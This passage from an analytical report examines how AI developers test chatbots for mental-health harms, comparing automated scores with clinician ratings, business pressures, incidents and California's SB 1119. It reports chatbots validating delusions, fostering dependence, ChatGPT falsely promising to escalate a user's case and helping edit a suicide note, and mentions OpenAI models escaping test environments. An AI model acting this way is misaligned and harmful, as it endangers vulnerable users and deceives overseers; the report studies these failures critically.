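| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The two new tests didn't exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. That version, which was ChatGPT's default for seven weeks, gave disallowed replies in nearly three-quarters of the hardest test conversations about delusions and mania.

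Like DelusionEval, the new tests use cases that earlier models handled badly, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on a fresh set of equally hard cases. Sampling error matters much less here, at only one or two percentage points, because each new test has more than 1,000 conversations.

"Not unsafe" is also a modest standard. Suppose a user writes that only ChatGPT understands her and that she has stopped answering her friends' calls. A reply with time-management tips would probably pass because it doesn't encourage her dependence, even though it ignores what she said.

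### What the clinicians found

Some of the more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI compared the October model's replies with GPT-4o's, and they found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. The next table shows the reduction in the rate of bad replies on each of OpenAI's three measures. The first column converts the compliance scores in OpenAI's announcement into reductions in failures.

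| Subject | Automated tests, against August's GPT-5 | Real traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The columns use different conversations and baselines, so some disagreement is natural. But GPT-4o was older and more prone to going along with delusions, so the comparison with it should show the larger improvement. The gap is also widest for the two subjects with new tests.

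One likely reason is that the automated judges apply the same taxonomies that OpenAI used to train the model, while the clinicians applied their own standards. This is a milder form of what happened in April, when thumbs-up ratings helped both to train the update and to approve it. I would therefore trust the clinicians' figures more than the judges', but OpenAI hasn't published enough of them. The announcement doesn't give the rates behind the 39% reduction, which could be a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%.

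The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If half the replies were desirable, two people randomly labeling replies at that rate would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If 80% were desirable, random labeling at that rate would produce 68% agreement, and the clinicians' kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

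Psychiatrists might disagree about OpenAI's own example of a good reply. In it, a man believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the model tells him that no "outside force can steal or insert your thoughts". It suggests breathing exercises, recommends a doctor or a friend, gives him the number of a crisis line and ends by encouraging him to keep talking. One psychiatrist might welcome the plain correction, while another might expect it to start an argument, or might object to encouraging a frightened man to keep talking to a chatbot.

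### The tests in OpenAI's newer system cards

OpenAI kept running these tests. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that the company announced higher scores for GPT-5.2 on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI also introduced simulated conversations with GPT-5.3 Instant and went on to use them regularly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes several kinds of test. One uses challenging examples from real traffic and scores "safe completion", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. Another checks whether the model notices danger in conversations about self-harm or violence where no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on these over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests or adds judgmental warnings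 to them.

Another set of tests covers users under 18 in six categories: self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, sexual content, graphic violence, and a combined category for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, and one of the two largest gains was in eating disorders, the subject with the least evidence about what happens to users. OpenAI had already trained the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay with these users and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

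These tests score only what the model writes, so they can't show whether an alert reaches a parent. A month later, the Youth AI Safety Institute found ChatGPT's most worrying failure in its alerts to parents.

The mental health tests with adversarial simulated users appear in the Astra card's chapter on health, next to HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list the same kind of mental health test.

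### Safety summaries

A chatbot that processes each conversation separately can miss a crisis that develops over several days. Suppose someone mentions on Monday that he is giving away his belongings, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how high a local bridge is. Without Monday's conversation, the question about the bridge looks like trivia.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" meant for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation. ChatGPT later uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time, separately from the memory that personalises ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should remain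 in use.

OpenAI tested the summaries and the training that went with them in four ways:

- In long single conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.
- Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.
- In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.
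- In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and replies written without them.

OpenAI doesn't say whether "improved by 50%" means 50 percentage points or a 50% relative increase. If the model had responded safely 40% of the time, the new rate would be 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, and a model released at 60% would still fail in two out of five such conversations.

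The accuracy score deserves more attention than the relevance score. If every inaccurate note lost one point, an average of 4.34 would mean that 66% of notes had a small error. If every note scored either 5 or 1, about 16% would be entirely wrong. The real mix is probably somewhere between, but the average doesn't show how many errors were minor, such as a slightly wrong date, and how many were serious, such as mistaking a novelist for a suicidal user.

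A mistaken note about that novelist could make ChatGPT too cautious when answering ordinary questions in later conversations. The test of everyday chats is somewhat reassuring, but a problem that affected only the few people with such notes would barely change an average over all users. A better test would measure how ChatGPT responds to people who once mentioned suicide and now want help with something else.

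By September, OpenAI was running its tests of hidden intent on Astra with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals across conversations. This is good practice because it shows how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the system around it.

When OpenAI introduced the summaries, they covered self-harm and harm to others but not delusions or emotional reliance. Those problems also build up over weeks and may be spread across many chats, but notes about them would be harder to write. "The user seems increasingly attached to ChatGPT" is a judgement, and it isn't clear what the chatbot should do with it, while a fact such as "the user mentioned a suicide plan on Monday" has an obvious use.

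### MentalHealthBench

Most people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot aren't in an emergency. They might be dealing with everyday stress or a difficult relationship, or trying to support someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (23 September 2026) argues that most tests focus on emergencies and apply broad criteria fixed in advance, so they reveal little about these other conversations. OpenAI developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and made it openly available.

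According to a machine-written brief from the Chinese news site DoNews, *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, ranging from everyday problems to emergencies. The simulated people include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries produced 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

Weighted criteria let experts say what matters in a particular conversation. The usual way to combine them is

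score = points for the criteria the reply meets ÷ points for all criteria

In an invented example, a man writes that his sister has stopped eating with the family and asks what to say to her. An expert might give 4 points for suggesting words that don't mention her weight, 5 for explaining which symptoms need urgent medical care, 2 for recognising that she may not want to talk, and 1 for being brief. A reply that does everything except explain the urgent symptoms gets 7 of the 12 points, or 58%. A brief reply that explains only those symptoms gets 6, or 50%.

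A test limited to users in crisis would leave this conversation out, because the man himself isn't in danger. Both replies would probably pass a test that only required them to be "not unsafe". The weighted rubric distinguishes between them, and it can also reward a chatbot for being useful.

The example also shows a weakness, because the reply that left out the most important point got the higher score. Someone has to decide whether a missing warning should only lower the score or fail the whole reply. Failing the reply seems safer when the omission is dangerous. MentalHealthBench is therefore useful as an addition to the crisis tests, but it should not replace them. OpenAI has used both since the benchmark came out. Its October cards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra list MentalHealthBench alongside the tests with simulated users.

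### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to people who may be suicidal. For the Claude 4.5 models, it wrote three kinds of synthetic requests. Some involved clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods of self-harm. Others were harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest were ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress.

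On single requests with clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 98.7% and Haiku 4.5 99.3%. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%, so Opus 4.5 failed half as often. The models almost never refused harmless requests (at most 0.075% of the time). These scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 89% to 93% for self-harm, because OpenAI deliberately chose cases that its models got wrong.

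Newer Claude models haven't improved on every measure. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app. It found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations with several turns, and did better with the safety instructions on claude.ai. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable in harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky behaviour less dangerous.

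Anthropic deserves credit for publishing results that make its newer models look worse. Changing the system prompt is also a quick way to protect the app's users. But a company that builds a companion chatbot on Claude's API doesn't automatically get Anthropic's prompt, so the regression could reach its users. Anthropic's protocol for suicidal users describes several layers of training, detection and response, and the Mythos 5 result shows why it matters which layer a test covers.

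Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also has a section on harmful manipulation, which is relevant to psychology. That section includes threat models, an assessment against a critical capability level (a threshold in Google's safety framework) and testing by outside organisations. But Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, so a model could pass the assessment and still agree with a user's delusions.

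OpenAI and Anthropic test more directly for harm to the user, so their approaches are easier to compare. The table uses the Astra card and Anthropic's reports on the 5 and 5.1 models, which preceded the current GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harms tested | Self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, with extra tests for under-18s that include eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm, within a wider group of tests on user wellbeing |
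| Conversations | Difficult examples from real traffic, long conversations and simulated users | Single requests and conversations with several turns |
| Designers | OpenAI, with clinicians reviewing definitions and helping to write tests | Anthropic |
| Latest results | Equal to or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all safety tests | Mixed compared with Mythos 5 |
| Response to a bad result | Further training and safeguards; no pass mark given for these tests | Changes to the claude.ai system prompt after regressions on suicide and self-harm |

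In describing these tests, neither company gives a score that would stop a release. OpenAI writes that it runs them without the surrounding safeguards to make sure the model meets its "safety bar", but doesn't give a number for that bar. In the same card, it describes a "blocking" evaluation of whether Astra is aligned enough for OpenAI's own staff to use. So OpenAI has tests that can stop a model, and it could say whether the psychological tests are among them.

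### Meta, xAI and Character.AI

Meta, xAI and Character.AI don't appear to have published pre-release scores for suicide, delusions and emotional reliance comparable to OpenAI's. The most detailed view of Meta's rules for what its chatbots could say came from a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters reported on in August 2025. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

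This case shows why outsiders need to see the rubric as well as the score. If Meta had tested a chatbot against that document, the chatbot could have flirted with a thirteen-year-old and passed. More testing would not have helped, because the people who approved the standard had accepted the behaviour.

xAI published a sycophancy score in its model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and it was worse than the score for Grok 4. That is at least a relevant measurement, but agreeing with a wrong answer to a factual question is quite different from agreeing with someone who believes he is a prophet. Grok 4.20's later results in DelusionEval suggest that xAI had good reason to run such a test itself.

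Character.AI took a more drastic step in November 2025 and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In ISO 14971 terms, it excluded a vulnerable group instead of showing that the product was safe for them. This can protect minors without any test of the chatbot, if the company can tell how old its users are. It does not show whether the product is safe for lonely or delusional adults.

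Outside tests such as Transluce's, which included Meta's models, fill part of the gap, but they can't show what a company knew when it launched a product.

### What an outsider can verify

An outsider can verify that a company reported a test on a given date, and can often see whether the new model did better than the old one. The Astra card came out on launch day, so OpenAI must have had its results by then. The October 2025 scores came out 24 days after the update, and they don't show which results OpenAI had when it decided to release the update.

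Even careful readers can't always tell what a score means. OpenAI's October announcement says 92% of replies on mental health and 97% on emotional reliance complied with its "desired behavior". The addendum has nearly identical figures for replies that were merely not disallowed, but a reply can meet that standard without showing the desired behavior.

The self-harm figures are harder to reconcile. The announcement puts the earlier GPT-5 model at 77%, but the addendum gives the August version 87.4% on one self-harm test and 80.5% on the other. No average of the two could be as low as 77%. OpenAI may have used a different set of conversations, but readers can't check.

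Model names can also cause confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use from August, one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and an older one in the company's coding and work tools. A tester who examined the wrong one could honestly report results that have little to do with what a distressed user would see. OpenAI also warns that it changes its tests and graders over time, so scores from different system cards usually can't be read as a single trend.

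Published numbers can be wrong. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly, and it recorded the correction in the card's change log. An outsider would struggle to find the same kind of mistake in a private test, because only the company can rerun the conversations.

MentalHealthBench is different because anyone can run it. An independent team could give the same conversations to GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini, use a fourth company's model as the judge, and have clinicians check a sample. The team could also catch a developer that reported only its best run. But as with VERA-MH, companies can tune their models to a public test, so a high score will mean less over time.

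Rerunning a company's tests can't establish whether a bad score would have delayed a launch. In OpenAI's own figures for the October update, the hallucination rate on factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, five months after the company had promised to treat hallucination as something that could block a release. Going ahead was probably the right decision, since the difference may have been too small to matter and the gains on mental health were a strong reason to release the update. But the published scores don't show who at OpenAI made that decision or how bad the result would have had to be to change it.

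## Why do companies test early, late or not at all?

Published scores rarely explain a release decision. There is better evidence about the pressures on the people who make these decisions. Most of it concerns OpenAI, where more than 40 current and former employees talked to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### Growth shows up before harm

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial in a company that had judged its work by impressive research demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

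OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong cited returning users as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Most of them probably do find it useful, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, almost a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A return rate doesn't distinguish those people from satisfied users.

Growth is also much easier to measure than harm, so a trial can show a clear gain in use but be too small to detect an increase in harm. Suppose a company gives a new version to 100,000 people and keeps another 100,000 on the old one, which half of users normally open on a given day. If the new version raises that share from 50% to 51%, the difference is more than four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the new version also causes a 10% rise in signs of psychosis or mania, then at OpenAI's rate of 0.07%,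 77 people would show them instead of 70, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the company would need about 2.4 million people in each group.

Even a severe case can take months to trace to a chatbot. *AI Psychosis: A Mental Health Crisis for the 21st Century* (The Observer, 2026) describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who talked for hours at a time with xAI's chatbot Grok and stopped sleeping. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. After doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act in April 2025, they let him keep his devices, and he went on messaging Grok. He learned of similar cases months later from a news article. His doctors now believe his chatbot use led to a psychotic episode, but in xAI's usage figures it would probably have looked like enthusiasm for the product.

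### Code Orange

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, writing that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that listed goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

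A company can meet such a target by attracting new users or by getting existing ones to come back more often. Suppose 800 million weekly users each open ChatGPT on 3.5 days a week, for an average of 400 million daily users. Without any new users, the company would reach its 5% target if each person opened the app on one more day about every six weeks. That would be harmless for most people, but an extra visit from someone who has stopped seeing friends counts the same toward the target as one from someone checking a recipe.

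The memo doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the target, and OpenAI's later models did better in outside tests involving delusions and suicide. A warm personality isn't necessarily dangerous either, since a chatbot can be kind to a frightened man without agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. The developer can check this by running the same conversations about delusions with every personality users can choose.

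The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* connects these decisions to a longer-term plan, citing a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction, among other things. A company with that ambition has a particular reason to measure whether its users see less of other people, because that change could look like success in its growth figures.

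Attachment also makes problems harder to fix after release. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users objected so strongly that the company restored the model for paying subscribers and didn't withdraw it permanently until February 2026, according to The Observer. Some users held a funeral for it. If OpenAI had found the problem before release, users wouldn't have lost a companion, and the company wouldn't have had to choose between its safety staff and its most loyal customers.

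### Rivals' launch dates

A release date put pressure on testing again after the alleged race to launch GPT-4o before Google's event in May 2024. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees' warnings were about security, not mental health, but the executives' reply suggests that the schedule still determined how long testing could take.

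xAI seems to have gone further. The Observer cites a Washington Post investigation according to which Elon Musk personally pushed for a more provocative Grok to revive its falling popularity. Former employees said Musk was working to make it "more unhinged". xAI didn't answer The Observer's request for comment.

Competition can lead even a careful company to skip a test. Suppose two companies are each considering a six-week trial before their next release. A company that waits alone loses some users to the other, but neither loses any if both wait. Each company therefore does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does, although both might prefer that they both ran the trial.

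Competition is less of an excuse for skipping a short test than a long one. Belli and colleagues put the cost of a full VERA-MH run at about $220, and a few hours of automated conversations won't make a company fall behind its competitors. Competition is a much better explanation for the lack of trials with people, which take weeks.

### Reasons not to look

A company may also prefer not to know how an update affects users, because test results can become evidence against it. If it records that an update makes users' delusions worse and releases it anyway, a plaintiff can later use the record to show that it knew. Adam Raine's parents, for example, cite the multi-turn self-harm score that OpenAI published for GPT-4o.

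There is no direct evidence that a company has skipped a psychological test for this reason. Legal risk can also encourage testing, since a plaintiff can argue that a company should have tested for a hazard it could foresee. The incentive not to test is probably strongest for hazards that outsiders haven't noticed yet.

Sometimes a company finds evidence of a risk but doesn't act on it. After OpenAI's study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI set the idea aside and returned to it months later, after reports of severe cases had come in.

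A break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it shouldn't need strong evidence, even though the study had real limits. A few weeks after publishing the study, OpenAI released the April 2025 update based on small A/B tests of what users liked, despite doubts from its own testers. OpenAI seems to have demanded better evidence for a feature that might reduce use than for an update that increased it.

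### The case for releasing first

There are good reasons not to hold every product back until someone has proved it safe. Some failures appear only when millions of people use a chatbot for weeks. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Brooks also took supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. A tester would probably not have written that persona in advance. Many of the best tests also depend on earlier releases. DelusionEval replays real chats, and OpenAI builds its hardest test sets from cases its models got wrong.

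Delay can also hurt people. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced bad replies about psychosis and mania by 65% in real use. If it had run an eight-week trial first, everyone would have kept the worse version until late November, including more than half a million people a week with possible signs of those conditions. Delay also keeps a better chatbot from lonely people who find some comfort in using one.

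Finally, adults are allowed to take risks with their own minds, such as by drinking, gambling or joining intense religious groups. Most people who want an affectionate chatbot won't be seriously harmed by it. Altman has defended erotica in ChatGPT by saying that the company should treat adults like adults.

The argument against delaying a release for testing is convincing when an update fixes a known danger and automated tests show no new one. It is much weaker for a new voice or a more flirtatious personality, because people can wait for those. The argument from free choice assumes that users know the risks, but nobody can warn them about a risk until someone has measured it. This argument is also weak for delusions, because a person who believes the chatbot's revelations doesn't see them as a risk.

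That leaves the argument from learning, which depends on how quickly a company notices harm and what it does then.

### Who notices harm after release?

OpenAI learned from real use, but slowly. Altman received the first strange emails in March 2025, and seven months later the company announced that it would routinely test for delusions and emotional reliance.

OpenAI has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm. A "tiny group" of reviewers has to go through millions of messages and is falling behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. By OpenAI's 2025 figures, 1.2 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each person would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff.

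A small team can still find out whether the product is getting worse. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 such conversations and find that the chatbot handled 10% of them badly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. They could repeat this every week with each new version. This monitoring can improve the next release, but it would not help most of the people in danger now, because reviewers would not read the conversations of the other million or more people.

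Users' reports of a problem may not be escalated either. When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", which Adler lists among its false promises. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's support service replied to Brooks but didn't escalate the case. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This suggests that the company could have detected the spiral without developing new tools, though it doesn't show that OpenAI was running the existing ones on his chats at the time.

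Detecting a risk is of little use unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described sending conversations about harming others to a small team that could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This choice is defensible because people might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send the police to their home, but it means that an adult's safety depends heavily on the chatbot's reply.

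A case involving threats to others, rather than psychological risk to the user, shows how difficult it can be to decide whether to act. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user who had described gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police. Managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

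Outsiders can't easily fill the gap because they rarely see the conversations. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT before her death, says that the chatbot helped edit Sophie's suicide note. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley has asked OpenAI to give researchers access to the chats of users who have died. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safeguards with clinicians. Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT came out.

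So learning is a better argument for a gradual release, with monitoring ready on the first day, than for a release to everyone at once. If OpenAI gave an update to 1% of its 800 million weekly users, the 8 million people who got it would be enough to detect the 10% rise in the earlier example. Even with the hypothetical false-alarm rate assumed earlier for OpenAI's estimates, the company would need only six or seven million people in each group. Small companies don't have that many users, so they have to rely more on testing before release.

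### What pulls the other way

Companies respond quickly to bad publicity when a fault is obvious. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days because users were mocking it. Comparisons between companies could put similar pressure on them to fix faults that most users never see. The Observer reports that Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher, tested five chatbots in conversations that became steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation went on. Google has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the new version appears safer, though there is no evidence that his test prompted the change. The test also shows that competition doesn't prevent companies from building much safer models, since OpenAI and Anthropic did so while competing for the same users.

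Lawsuits raise the cost of a bad release. By April 2026 The Observer had found at least 26 cases, in court or in news reports, in which people blamed a chatbot for a death or a serious psychiatric crisis. In June several states were investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The company pointed to its age prediction, parental controls and safeguards for people in difficult situations. A share sale may add to the pressure from lawsuits, because investors will want to know what the claims could cost, but it also gives the company another reason to show growth.

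Employees can object from inside a company or leave it. After Johannes Heidecke gave a talk at OpenAI in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues told him how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. Andrea Vallone, who helped shape how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis, was due to leave at the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

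Neither departure shows that psychological testing got worse. A resignation can alert the public, but the company also loses someone who might have objected to the next release.

### What happened to adult mode

OpenAI announced its plan for erotic conversations before its advisers had assessed it. Altman announced the plan on X in October 2025 without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI said it would ask its new eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI how erotica might affect users.

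TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* gives the planned date as December 2025, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives it as the start of 2026. In January the council met company officials and unanimously opposed the plan. NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* reports that members warned that users might become emotionally attached to the chatbot and that minors might get access. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

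OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. According to The Decoder, roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then lock out more adults.

OpenAI kept working on the feature, which it limited to text. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users and needed more time to get the experience right. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also shut down its video app Sora that week.

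According to The Observer, employees had argued that pornography went against OpenAI's mission, while investors feared it would complicate relations with business customers and attract regulators. The company was also cutting back its consumer projects before the share sale. OpenAI said it had other priorities and still believed in the principle behind adult mode.

The council got the result it wanted, but probably not because of its advice. OpenAI continued with adult mode for about two months after the January meeting and stopped when its investors, staff and business plans all gave it reasons to. If OpenAI had expected adult mode to bring in many paying users immediately, the same advice might have made no difference. One council member told The Observer that the members had agreed only to advise and found the experience "sobering". The member also said that they mostly meet employees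 who already take these problems seriously, and don't know how OpenAI estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis.

### Changing the incentives

Several changes could make early testing more attractive, and each deals with a different pressure.

| Change | Pressure it weakens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give the release decision to someone without a growth target | Good usage figures outweigh testers' doubts | The chief executive overrules or replaces that person |
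| Leave signs of dependence out of growth figures | Targets reward unhealthy use | Software misses some dependent users and wrongly flags others |
| Publish a reply whenever advisers object | Ignoring advice costs nothing | The company picks agreeable advisers |
| Let researchers study chats linked to serious harm | Harm stays hidden or takes months to trace | Private details leak, or the company chooses which cases to share |
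| Have a regulator require the same minimum tests of everyone | Rivals gain by skipping tests | The tests go out of date, or companies tune their models to them |

Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law project has brought seven of the lawsuits against OpenAI, argues for an outside regulator. She cites OpenAI's reversals over adult mode as evidence that companies shouldn't release and withdraw products as they like. A common rule is the only change in the table that directly addresses the race between companies, because no company would lose users by waiting if all had to wait. It would also remove the advantage of not knowing the risks, since every company would have a score on file. Lawmakers could instead stop plaintiffs from using test results in court, but injured users would then lose their best evidence of what a company knew.

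Separating the release decision from growth targets is quicker, because a company can do it without waiting for a law. Turley oversaw the April 2025 update and later announced Code Orange, so the same executive was responsible for both the product's behaviour and its growth. That is normal in a software company and doesn't imply bad faith, but someone whose success depends on the number of daily users will find it hard to take a few testers' unease seriously enough.

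Besides a new title, the person who decides would also need test results on harm that are as clear as the usage figures, and a pass mark the company set before anyone saw how popular the new version was.

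## Which laws require an assessment before release?

From 1 July 2027, California will require companies to assess how a companion chatbot could harm children before they release it or substantially change it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. China also requires assessments of humanlike AI services. EU rules and US medical device law do not cover most of the psychological risks of a general-purpose chatbot.

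### Who has to comply in California

The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026). *Companion chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names ChatGPT and Gemini as possible examples. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges offer only for education or employers offer only to staff.

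Most of the duties fall on operators that allow children to use their chatbots. An operator must determine each user's age, mainly from a signal that phones and app stores will send to developers, or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that bars under-18s only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Character.AI, which in 2025 stopped minors from having open-ended conversations, might never have to do a risk assessment. The law is less clear about whether an operator must do one if it treats every user as a child instead of checking ages. The clause that allows this mentions the safeguards and the data rules, but not the risk assessment.

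Most of the reports of harm that Morrin and colleagues analysed concerned adults. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy asked for the law to cover all users, but lawmakers didn't do so. Adults will still benefit if a company fixes the model that everyone uses, but not if it fixes only the settings for teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens consists largely of such settings.

### What the assessment must contain

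An operator has to consider four "covered harms" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

The phrase "reasonable child" could let a company argue that the law doesn't cover harm from a reply that wouldn't affect an ordinary fifteen-year-old but might be dangerous to one who is becoming manic. This argument would be harder to make about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, because they also cause physical harm, for which the law has no such test.

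The written assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm and describe the methods in general terms. It must cite the public benchmarks and research the company consulted, and name or describe any outside experts who helped design new tests. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice, which is sensible because companies can tune their models to public tests.

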